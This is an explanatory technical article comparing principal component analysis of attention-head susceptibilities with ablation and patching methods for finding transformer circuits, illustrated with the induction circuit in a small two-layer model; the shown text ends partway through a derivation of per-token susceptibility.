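# Finding attention-head circuits with principal component analysis, compared with ablation

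## Attention heads, circuits and principal component analysis

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier parts of a text to the current one. Some computations need several heads, with one head using another's output. A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs.

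To find out which heads in a trained transformer work together as a circuit, researchers usually pick a behaviour, disable heads one after another, and check whether the behaviour suffers. This works well for behaviours that somebody has already thought of. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the research group Timaeus, proposed a method that does not need a task in advance. They measure how strongly each head responds to small changes in the training data, put the responses in a table, and use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to look for heads whose responses rise and fall together. They tried the method on a small language model in which earlier work had already mapped one circuit.

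### Next-token prediction and attention heads

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, spaces and punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given a context x, a model with weights w assigns to every token y in the vocabulary a probability p(y | x, w) of coming next. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really do come next get high probabilities. At a single position, the per-token loss measures how badly the model did:

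loss = −log p(y | x, w),

where y is the token that in fact follows x. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of one, about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. A model that spread its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens would have a loss of about 8.5 everywhere. Training pushes down the average over a great deal of text. The average hides a lot, though, since two models with the same average can be good at quite different tokens.

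A transformer has a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text, which begins as an encoding of the token there. Every layer adds its output to these vectors, and later layers read the running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The attention heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

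At position i, a head computes a query from the vector at that position. It also computes a key from the vector at each position j up to and including i. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight Aᵢⱼ that the head gives to position j, and the weights for each i sum to one. When Aᵢⱼ is large, the head "attends" from i to j. Its output at position i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and M is a matrix that belongs to the head. The formula separates two matters. Queries and keys settle which position the information comes from, while M settles what information moves and how it affects the destination.

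Even in a single layer, such a head can link the current token to one earlier token and so raise the probability of a particular continuation. After "keep … in", for example, it can make "mind" more likely. But where the head attends and what it outputs are determined separately, which leads to odd mistakes. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

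Heads in successive layers can do more, because a later head reads vectors that earlier heads have written to. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. If the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's queries or keys, it changes where the later head attends. If it feeds into the content that the later head moves, the two act like one combined head. Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, so most pairs barely interact. The weights determine whether a given pair interacts, and one can estimate this by multiplying the matrices through which one head writes and the other reads, then measuring the size of the product.

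### The induction circuit

In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, composition seemed to serve mainly to continue repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule for continuing them as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Their example is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where the rule favours "sat" as the next word. If each word is one token, the computation runs as follows.

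1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "sat" now encodes both "sat" and the fact that "cat" came before it.
2. In the later layer, an induction head forms a query at the final "cat". The query matches keys of positions that follow a "cat".
3. The induction head builds its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at "sat" therefore matches, and the head attends there.
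4. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

The keys are in effect shifted by one position, so the head attends to "sat" and not to the earlier "cat". One layer is not enough for this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, the token to copy and the second occurrence of its predecessor initially share no information. One head has to carry information about "cat" to the position of "sat" before another head can find it there.

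Induction heads work regardless of what the tokens mean. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) relies on this when it applies the standard probe for them, which gives the model a sequence of random tokens twice and measures how much each head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. Random text contains no familiar phrases, so a head can't score well just by having memorized common sequences.

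Circuits in trained models are messier than this pair of heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to label images from examples in its context. Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. Three previous-token heads fed them, with no one-to-one pairing between the two types. These head types also appear in larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports eight or nine previous-token heads and three or four induction heads in each of three models of the billion-parameter class. Larger models also contain MLP layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. The mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in these models, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A method for finding circuits should therefore handle groups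 of uneven size, with some redundancy within them.

### The test model

Baker and colleagues worked with a model that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, had trained for a different study. It has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. The usual notation gives layer and head, counting from zero, so that 1:6 is head 6 in layer 1, the later of the two layers. The other particulars are these:

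| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,355,016 |
| Length of the vector at each position | 256 |
| Vocabulary | 5,000 tokens, cut down from the 50,000 of GPT-2 |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens |
| Training | 50,000 steps of 100 contexts each, about 5 billion tokens |
| Data | a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code |

The model is very small by current standards, and training it took about six hours on one A100 GPU. A one-layer version has 3,091,336 parameters, of which the eight attention heads account for only about 264,000, or roughly 33,000 each. Most of the rest are in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions.

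Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the order in which the model's abilities appeared. For the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Previous-token heads formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

At the end of training, heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. Baker and colleagues also count 0:5, which attends mostly to the current token, as part of the induction circuit, although the idealized account has no such head. The other six heads in layer 1 are multigram heads. Removing them mainly hurts the prediction of common token sequences, with or without gaps. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) assigned these labels in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local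 Learning Coefficient*, using attention patterns and the effects of disabling heads. The results of a new method can be checked against these labels.

The model has four versions, called seeds. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), the three additional seeds have the same architecture and training distribution as the first, but different starting weights and a different order of training batches. A grouping of heads that appears in only one seed might be an accident of that training run.

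Sixteen heads can form 65,519 different groups of two or more. In a model this small, one could perhaps disable every group in turn. With a few hundred heads that is impossible, so the search must be narrowed.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis can be applied to any table of numbers, whatever they mean. In structural inference, the table has one column per head and one row per token in its context. Each entry is a susceptibility, which measures how the head responds when that token in that context becomes slightly more frequent in the data.

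The raw material is the covariance between pairs of columns. To compute it for columns j and k, subtract from each column its own mean, multiply the two columns row by row, and average the products:

cov(j, k) = Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − mean of j)(xᵢₖ − mean of k) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of rows. The covariance is positive if the two columns tend to be high in the same rows, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Columns with a wide spread produce large covariances for that reason alone. Analysts therefore often standardize the table first, rescaling each column to mean zero and standard deviation one. The covariances then become correlations, which lie between −1 and 1.

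With sixteen columns there are 120 pairs, too many to read off by eye. Principal component analysis condenses them. It gives each column a weight, multiplies the columns by their weights, and adds them up into a single new column. Among all sets of weights whose squares sum to one, the first principal component (PC1) is the set for which the new column varies most. PC2 is the set that gives the most variation while leaving the new column uncorrelated with the one from PC1, and so on for PC3 and the rest. The weights are the loadings, and the values in the new column are the scores. In matrix terms, if S is the table of all covariances and a the list of loadings, the variance of the new column is aᵀSa, and the solutions satisfy

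Sa = λa,

so that each component is an eigenvector of S and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. Dividing λ by the total variance of the table gives the share that the component explains.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate this with nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 explains 78.8% of the variance, and all its loadings have the same sign, so it amounts to overall size. PC2 explains 16.7% and captures an aspect of shape, with negative loadings on the three measurements of length and positive loadings on the six of height and width. After size is accounted for, PC2 distinguishes teeth that are short for their height and width from those that are long for them.

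Heads can behave in the same way. Suppose four imaginary heads, A, B, C and D, have standardized columns. A and B have a correlation of 0.95, as do C and D, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.85. PC1 has equal loadings on all four heads and explains 91% of the variance. PC2 explains only 6%, but its loadings are positive on A and B and negative on C and D, so it separates the two pairs. A component can therefore capture the interesting structure while explaining little of the variance.

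The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, because one can flip all its loadings as long as one also flips all its scores. If PC1 has equal loadings on every head, the loadings of each later component must sum to zero, so some heads will have positive loadings and others negative ones whatever the data. A split into positive and negative heads is therefore not evidence of a circuit by itself. Evidence could come from which heads fall in each group and whether the same split appears again in another seed.

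Ablation removes a head's output, and patching replaces it with the head's output on another input. In both cases, the researcher intervenes on the running model and measures how its predictions change. Structural inference disables nothing and looks for heads whose measurements vary together. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues compare this reasoning to the "guilt-by-association" logic biologists use to group genes whose activity is correlated across samples. However, correlated responses don't establish that heads work together. Two heads might respond alike only because both have memorized the same phrases. Heads that do work together, such as a previous-token head and an induction head, may also respond differently because their jobs are so different. An advantage of structural inference is that the scores also show which tokens drive a principal component, so the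 analysis, as *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes it, couples patterns in the data to parts of the model. A researcher can therefore identify a candidate group of heads and the kind of text it responds to before having to guess what the group does.

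## How ablation and patching find circuits

To use ablation or patching, a researcher needs a behaviour, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and a number that measures how well the model does it. When the researcher changes a head's output, the later parts of the model run as usual, using the changed output.

### What replaces a head's output

| Technique | What the researcher replaces | Replacement | What the researcher measures |
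|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A head's output | Zeros | Rise in loss |
| Mean ablation | A head's output | Its average over a dataset | Rise in loss |
| Resample ablation | A head's output | Its output on another text, picked at random | Rise in loss |
| Activation patching | A head's output on one prompt | Its output on a matched prompt | Change in the preference for the right answer |
| Path patching | The part of a head's effect that travels along one route | The value from an ablated or mismatched run | Change in loss or preference |

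For all three kinds of ablation, a head's score is the model's loss with the head ablated minus its loss with the head intact. Zero ablation is the simplest, but it also removes any constant that the head adds on every text, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies from text to text. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different text, so later layers receive information about the wrong text. Wang and colleagues tried all three on the test model. For resample ablation, they processed texts in batches of 25 and gave each text the head's output on a neighbouring text in the batch.

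Activation patching needs pairs of prompts. The researcher stores a head's output on one prompt and inserts it while the model runs on the other. A common task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A matched prompt might end with "Mary gave an apple to", which makes "John" the right answer. The usual measure Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before computing probabilities.

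This can go in two directions, noising and denoising. If a is the first prompt, a′ the matched one and h the head, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the effects in essence as

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, with h from a′)

denoising effect = Y(a′, with h from a) − Y(a′).

Noising tests whether the model needs a head's normal output, and denoising tests whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, noising one leaves the behaviour intact, while denoising either restores it. If both heads are needed, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does not restore it.

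Path patching is used when a head affects the prediction in more than one way. A layer-0 head, for example, can feed several heads in layer 1 and also change the prediction directly. Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure how much head 1:5, which matches brackets, depends on the multigram heads in layer 0. They ran the model with those layer-0 heads mean-ablated and stored the output of 1:5. Then they ran the intact model on the same text and replaced only the output of 1:5 with the stored one, so any rise in loss had to come through 1:5. The loss rose on artificial sentences with nested brackets, but the effect was small for unnested brackets by the end of training, so 1:5 seems to need the layer-0 heads only when brackets are nested.

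### How the heads of the test model got their labels

To see which tokens a head in the first seed matters for, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated it, ran the model on 100,000 samples of training text, and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then tried to fit each of these tokens to four templates, in a fixed order:

1. Repeated sequences. The next token completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the head attends most to the position where a previous-token head or an induction head should look.
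2. Brackets. The next token closes something that the text opened earlier. The definition is wide and takes in quotation marks, "neither … nor" and questions such as "Why … ?".
3. Skip n-grams. The token completes a sequence with a gap, from a preset list that includes "prevent … from".
4. N-grams. The stretch of text from the most-attended position to the next token turns up at least twice among the collected tokens.

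A head went with whichever template fitted most of its tokens, even if that was well under half of them. The researchers also read through examples, including those that no template fitted. The labels rest on the following evidence:

| Label | Heads | Main basis | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Attention scores | Tokens found by ablation |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Attention pattern | None that settles its role |
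| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Attention scores | Tokens found by ablation |
| Multigram | 1:0 to 1:5, and 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Ablation, after setting the other types aside | Inspection of examples |
| Bracket-matching (a subtype of multigram) | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Ablation | Inspection, above all for 0:7; path patching for 1:5 |

Hoogland and colleagues had already used attention scores to pick out heads 0:1, 0:4, 1:6 and 1:7. Ablation then showed that removing induction head 1:6 hurts predictions more than removing the other induction head on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. Wang and colleagues write that they do not yet fully understand what the current-token head, 0:5, does.

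The bracket-matching label is much better supported for some heads than for others. The bracket template fitted 98% of the collected tokens for head 1:5 but only 43.2% for 1:3, where skip n-grams accounted for another 32.6%. Many of the "brackets" that 1:3 closes are constructions like "neither … nor". For 0:7, the bracket template fitted 23.4% of the tokens, and the label depends on a manual reading of the rest. The program had missed some bracket matches among them because its rule for quotation marks was too strict.

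These labels aren't ground truth. If the samples were full contexts of 1,024 tokens, the 1,000 most affected tokens are about one in 100,000, so the labels show where a head matters most but give little information about what it does on ordinary text. The templates also use attention, so the ablation and attention evidence are not independent. The size of the ablation score would not have been enough to sort the heads. When Wang and colleagues tracked the scores during training, 1:7 stood out clearly, but 1:6 looked much more like the multigram heads.

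### Heads that back each other up

Scoring heads one at a time can go badly wrong if one head covers for another. Here is an invented example, with two heads A and B and the loss on some task:

| Heads removed | Loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – |
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| A and B | 3.00 | 2.50 |

A researcher who ablated the heads one at a time would rank both near the bottom of the list. The two separate increases in loss add up to 0.07, but removing both heads raises the loss by 2.50. Suppose B adds very little unless A's output is missing. The researcher could then remove A while holding B at its output from the intact model. B could not compensate, and the loss might rise to 2.90, which would show that A accounted for nearly all of the two heads' contribution in the intact model.

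*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads in a large language model, a later layer appears to take over its function, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair head by head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of the Pile. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, even on the 2% of tokens where the head's own direct effect was greatest. The repair was imperfect, so ablation still left a small, noticeable change. Single-head ablation may therefore understate a head's importance without missing it altogether.

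Noising can also rank heads incorrectly. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, the IOI circuit contains "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backups for them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used plain noising, the backups scored 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. They then held downstream heads at their original values and averaged over different choices of heads to hold. This raised the primary name movers' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' score to 0.60.

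In the two-layer test model, later heads can compensate only for the loss of a layer-0 head, because no attention layer comes after layer 1. Heads within layer 1 can still mask each other's effects. If 1:6 and 1:7 each push the probability of the right token close to one, removing either will barely change the loss.

Redundancy might even be the normal outcome of training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a theoretical result that, on hierarchical data, gradient descent favours symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components. When one component is ablated, others can then always compensate. Researchers could ablate heads in groups instead, but even GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three.

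### Automating the search

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the search by pruning. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value carried by each edge, one edge at a time, with a value from a mismatched prompt or with zero. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

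The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders a deletion. If two edges are redundant with each other, it deletes the one it visits first and must then keep the other. The circuit it finds can therefore depend on the arbitrary order in which it visits edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tested this by changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, with the threshold fixed, and obtained substantially different circuits.

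Trying edges individually is also slow. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the cost of exact scores at two runs of the model per edge and prompt. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a is an activation on the clean prompt and a′ the same activation on the mismatched one, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂Y/∂a,

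where the derivative gives the rate at which the measure Y changes with the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything needed to score all the edges at once. The version that scores edges is called edge attribution patching, or EAP.

The estimate assumes that Y changes at a constant rate from a to a′, which is often false. In an invented example, Y = min(a, 1), so Y rises with the activation up to 1 and is flat after that. The clean activation is 3 and the mismatched one is 0. The true change in Y is −1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five points at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, which is much closer to the true change.

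*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a similar effect inside attention. Attention weights must sum to one, so when one falls, the others rise and may bring in the same information. The gradient can then vanish even for an influential attention score. The paper's method, GIM, adjusts the gradient to approximate changing several scores at once.

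EAP-IG interpolates between the two inputs, and the activation may change by different amounts at each step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, therefore multiply each slope by how far the activation moves in that step. They prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, their score ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching does, a guarantee that EAP-IG lacks.

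### Benchmark results

The main benchmark for these methods is MIB, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built from four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. To test a circuit C, they patch everything outside it with values from a mismatched prompt and see how much of the behaviour is left:

faithfulness = (Y of the circuit − Y with everything patched) / (Y of the full model − Y with everything patched).

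A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and reports the average distance from 1, known as CMD. Lower is better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published scores for a competition on MIB's private test set. These are the scores for three cases in which all the methods listed have results:

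| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The last method repeatedly resamples the training prompts and drops edges whose scores keep changing sign. It does well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B it scores 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09 (lower is better).

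Surprisingly, exact patching of single edges isn't always the best method. Mueller and colleagues report that its CMD on IOI is 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. They suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is so slow, and that the effects of patching single edges may poorly predict the effect of patching many together. The second reason is the backup problem again.

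Newer methods have improved on these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, another gradient-based method, has the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama-3.1 and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues presented JuntaLearner, which patches heads in sets. It draws sets at random, measures the joint effect of each, makes heads from effective sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually shrinks the sets. On MIB's public test set, a single run without tuning had a better CMD than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, a strong recent method.

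However, a low CMD may not mean that a method finds good small circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the average gives as much weight to circuits with 50–51% of the components as to those with 1–2%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% and everything above it would still get a CMD of about 0.02. They add two measures. The first is how much of the behaviour disappears when one patches the circuit itself, and the second subtracts the damage this does to other tasks. On both, JuntaLearner did better than EAP-IG across five tasks, including induction, and three models of up to 8 billion parameters. It did at least as well as exact patching of single heads.

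A method can also score high on faithfulness without finding the known circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, kept each circuit and set everything else to zero. CDT had a perfect faithfulness of 1.000 but found none of the heads in the known circuit. EAP scored 0.883 and found 60% of them in 66 seconds. ACDC scored 0.039 and found 13% in 3,322 seconds. These results come from a single run that scored whole components, which may be unfair to a method designed to prune edges. On Greater-Than, a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt, *IBCircuit* (2026) found that ACDC recovered the known circuit better than the paper's own newer method did.

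### The choice of replacement and measure

A trained head may never output a vector of zeros, so if zero ablation hurts the model, that could be because the head's information matters or because later layers received an input unlike anything in training. Mean ablation has the same problem, since the mean of many outputs may not resemble any of them. There is a small sign of this problem in the test model, where head 1:3's zero-ablation score peaks about 6,500 steps into training. Wang and colleagues saw no such peak with mean or resample ablation. Otherwise the three methods gave broadly similar curves. Resampling separated the types of head best, but the differences were small enough that the researchers used mean ablation by default.

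The usual fix is to patch in values from a real, matched prompt, so that each head's output is one it produces on some text. Results on the MIB benchmark favour this approach. EAP's score on IOI with GPT-2 small improves from 0.29 with mean values to 0.03 with matched prompts (lower is better). But MIB also tests circuits with matched prompts, which, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, gives an advantage to methods that search in the same way. The fix is also incomplete. One head responds to one text while all the others respond to a different text, so each output may be normal even though the combination never occurs in ordinary use.

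The circuit also depends on the matched prompts, because they partly define the task. Mueller and colleagues observe that if the researcher replaces a name in the IOI prompt with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name, and the circuit may differ. Méloux and colleagues made the mismatched input by adding random noise to each token's encoding. When they varied the amount of noise from 0.01 to 5, the circuits in GPT-2 small changed. This may not be a flaw, since small and large disturbances test different things about a model, but it means that a circuit is specific to the comparison used to find it.

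Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become extreme when the full model's effect is small. For one prompt on subject–verb agreement, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness was 0.267 away from 1 for a circuit of 31 edges, and that this distance rose to about 80 for larger circuits, even though more edges should make a circuit better. They trace such extremes mainly to prompts on which the full model barely responds to the change from plural to singular. If the change shifts the full model's preference by 0.002 and the circuit's by 0.042, the ratio is 21, although the two shifts differ by only 0.04. When the researchers measured the difference instead, the prompts with weak responses no longer looked worse.

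### How much the circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues tested whether repeating an EAP-IG search with slightly different data finds the same circuit. They used IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small and two models with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit gave a different answer from the full model.

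| What changed between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Share of prompts with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New sets of prompts from a common source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The researchers tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of the averages reaches it. The rows are not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. A resample with replacement also contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so the first row partly reflects having less data.

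Some of the variation comes from the model and some from the approximation. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, different ways of scoring and averaging gave circuits whose Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. The Greater-Than figure is low partly because the two circuits differ in size. One has 10 edges and the other 28, so the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller. The IOI figure compares circuits of 9 and 6 edges that share only one edge. None of the IOI circuits in this comparison was a good account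 of the model, since each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared this kind of disagreement with chance. It varied the method, the type of ablation, the measure, the size of the circuit and several other choices, for one model and one task. The resulting circuits had an instability of 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits of the same size. The searches therefore pick up something real, but two defensible analyses can still produce quite different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also found that EAP's circuits for IOI changed when only the names in the prompts changed, even though the choice of names is irrelevant to the task.

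One reply is that better estimates reduce the problem. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. Across these sets, the circuits found by their corrected version of EAP-IG overlapped at least as much as those found by the original, and often more. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between runs with 40 random seeds. Each run applied 1,000 random deletions. That result is for image classification, and the seeds were for the search procedure, so it doesn't show that separately trained language models would have the same circuits.

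The other reply is that the model uses different circuits for prompts that people regard as the same task. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. The figure of 0.799 for paraphrases doesn't cover subject–verb agreement, so it conflicts with this result less than it seems to. If Wu and colleagues are right, averaging over templates blends several circuits into one, and more data won't help. Researchers would also have reason to doubt that a model has one circuit for a task they chose in advance.

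None of these overlap scores compares language models that differ only in training seed. The closest evidence is in earlier studies that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reviews. Small networks trained on a mathematical task consistently learned the same general algorithm, but their specific representations varied from seed to seed. In the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a circuit's components could change during training while its overall algorithm stayed the same. Head numbers therefore mean little outside a single trained model, so Wang and colleagues had to identify the induction and previous-token heads again for the other three seeds of the test model.

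## How a head's susceptibility is defined and estimated

To measure a head's susceptibility, Baker and colleagues change its weights, whereas ablation and patching change its output. They make many small random changes and record how the loss varies on different tokens. From these records they calculate, without retraining the model, how the head would respond to a slight shift in the data distribution.

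### The localized posterior

Let q be the distribution of the training data, L(w) the average per-token loss on it, and w* the weights at the end of training. The random changes follow a probability distribution over weights, the localized posterior, whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior describes which weights remain plausible after n data points. Here the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss counts, and the term with γ keeps w close to w*. Sampling the full posterior of a neural network isn't feasible, and that posterior would describe a whole population of models, when the aim is to study one.

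For the test model, Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. If two settings of the weights are equally far from w* and one has a loss 0.1 higher, the higher-loss setting has e⁻³, or about 5%, of the other's density. The γ term alone would give each weight a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058, around its trained value. Below, ⟨f⟩ is the average of f over this distribution.

The theory requires w* to be a local minimum of the loss. Elliott and Murfet (2026) point out in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that in practice w* is only the point where training ended.

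### The loss that belongs to one head

Write v for the weights of one head, u for all the other weights, and K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the rise in loss. The observable, which is the quantity whose average the method tracks, is

φ(w) = δ(u − u*) K(w).

The Dirac delta δ(u − u*) is zero unless every weight outside the head has its trained value, so φ measures the rise in loss when only the head's weights vary. The notation ⟨f⟩₁ means the average of f over these variations. If the head's weights can change a lot without making predictions worse, ⟨K⟩₁ is small.

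Multiplied by nβ, this average estimates the head's local learning coefficient λ, a quantity from singular learning theory, which studies models whose weights can change in some directions without changing the predictions. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain that the volume of weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε to the power λ. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. For two weights a and b with loss (a + b)², only the sum affects the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A low coefficient therefore means that the weights can change in many directions with little or no effect on the loss on the data.

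### Shifting the data

Now let the data shift slightly towards some probe distribution q′, such as legal texts or computer code:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′.

The average loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on the probe data minus the loss on the original data. This changes the localized posterior, and with it the average of φ. The susceptibility χ is the rate of that change at h = 0, divided by nβ:

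χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh.

Measuring this directly would mean sampling a new distribution for every probe. A short proof shows that samples from the original distribution are enough. The average of φ at shift h is a ratio N(h)/Z(h), where

N(h) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ(L + hΔL) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²) dw

and Z(h) is the same integral without φ.

1. Differentiating the exponential with respect to h brings down a factor −nβΔL. At h = 0, therefore, N′/Z = −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩.
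2. By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z), which equals −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ + nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩.
3. Dividing by nβ gives

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

In physics, this result is called the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. The way a system fluctuates on its own determines how it responds to a small push. Elliott and Murfet illustrate it with a standard model of a magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They put a wall down the middle with a single gap in it, picked one spin in the left half, and measured how it covaried with the total spin of each half. At an intermediate temperature, its covariance with its own half reached at least 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the wall could be detected from the fluctuations alone. Near the critical temperature, where correlations stretch across the whole grid,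 the ratio fell towards one. What can be learned from fluctuations therefore depends on the temperature, which the researcher has to choose when studying a neural network.

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of "rate of change" of the local learning coefficient. This is only roughly right, because their observable still uses the original loss L when the data shift. If the observable's loss shifted too, the derivative would have a second term, the average change in ΔL when the head's weights vary.

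The response is also a property of the posterior, so a model that continued training on shifted data might behave differently. *Response-Relevant Information* makes a related point about reproducibility.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that susceptibilities are sampled averages, so they provide no independent continuation of training for checking whether the response is reproducible.

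### One token at a time

A probe can be as small as a single token y in a single context x. With ℓ(w) for its per-token loss, the per-token susceptibility is

χ(x, y) = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

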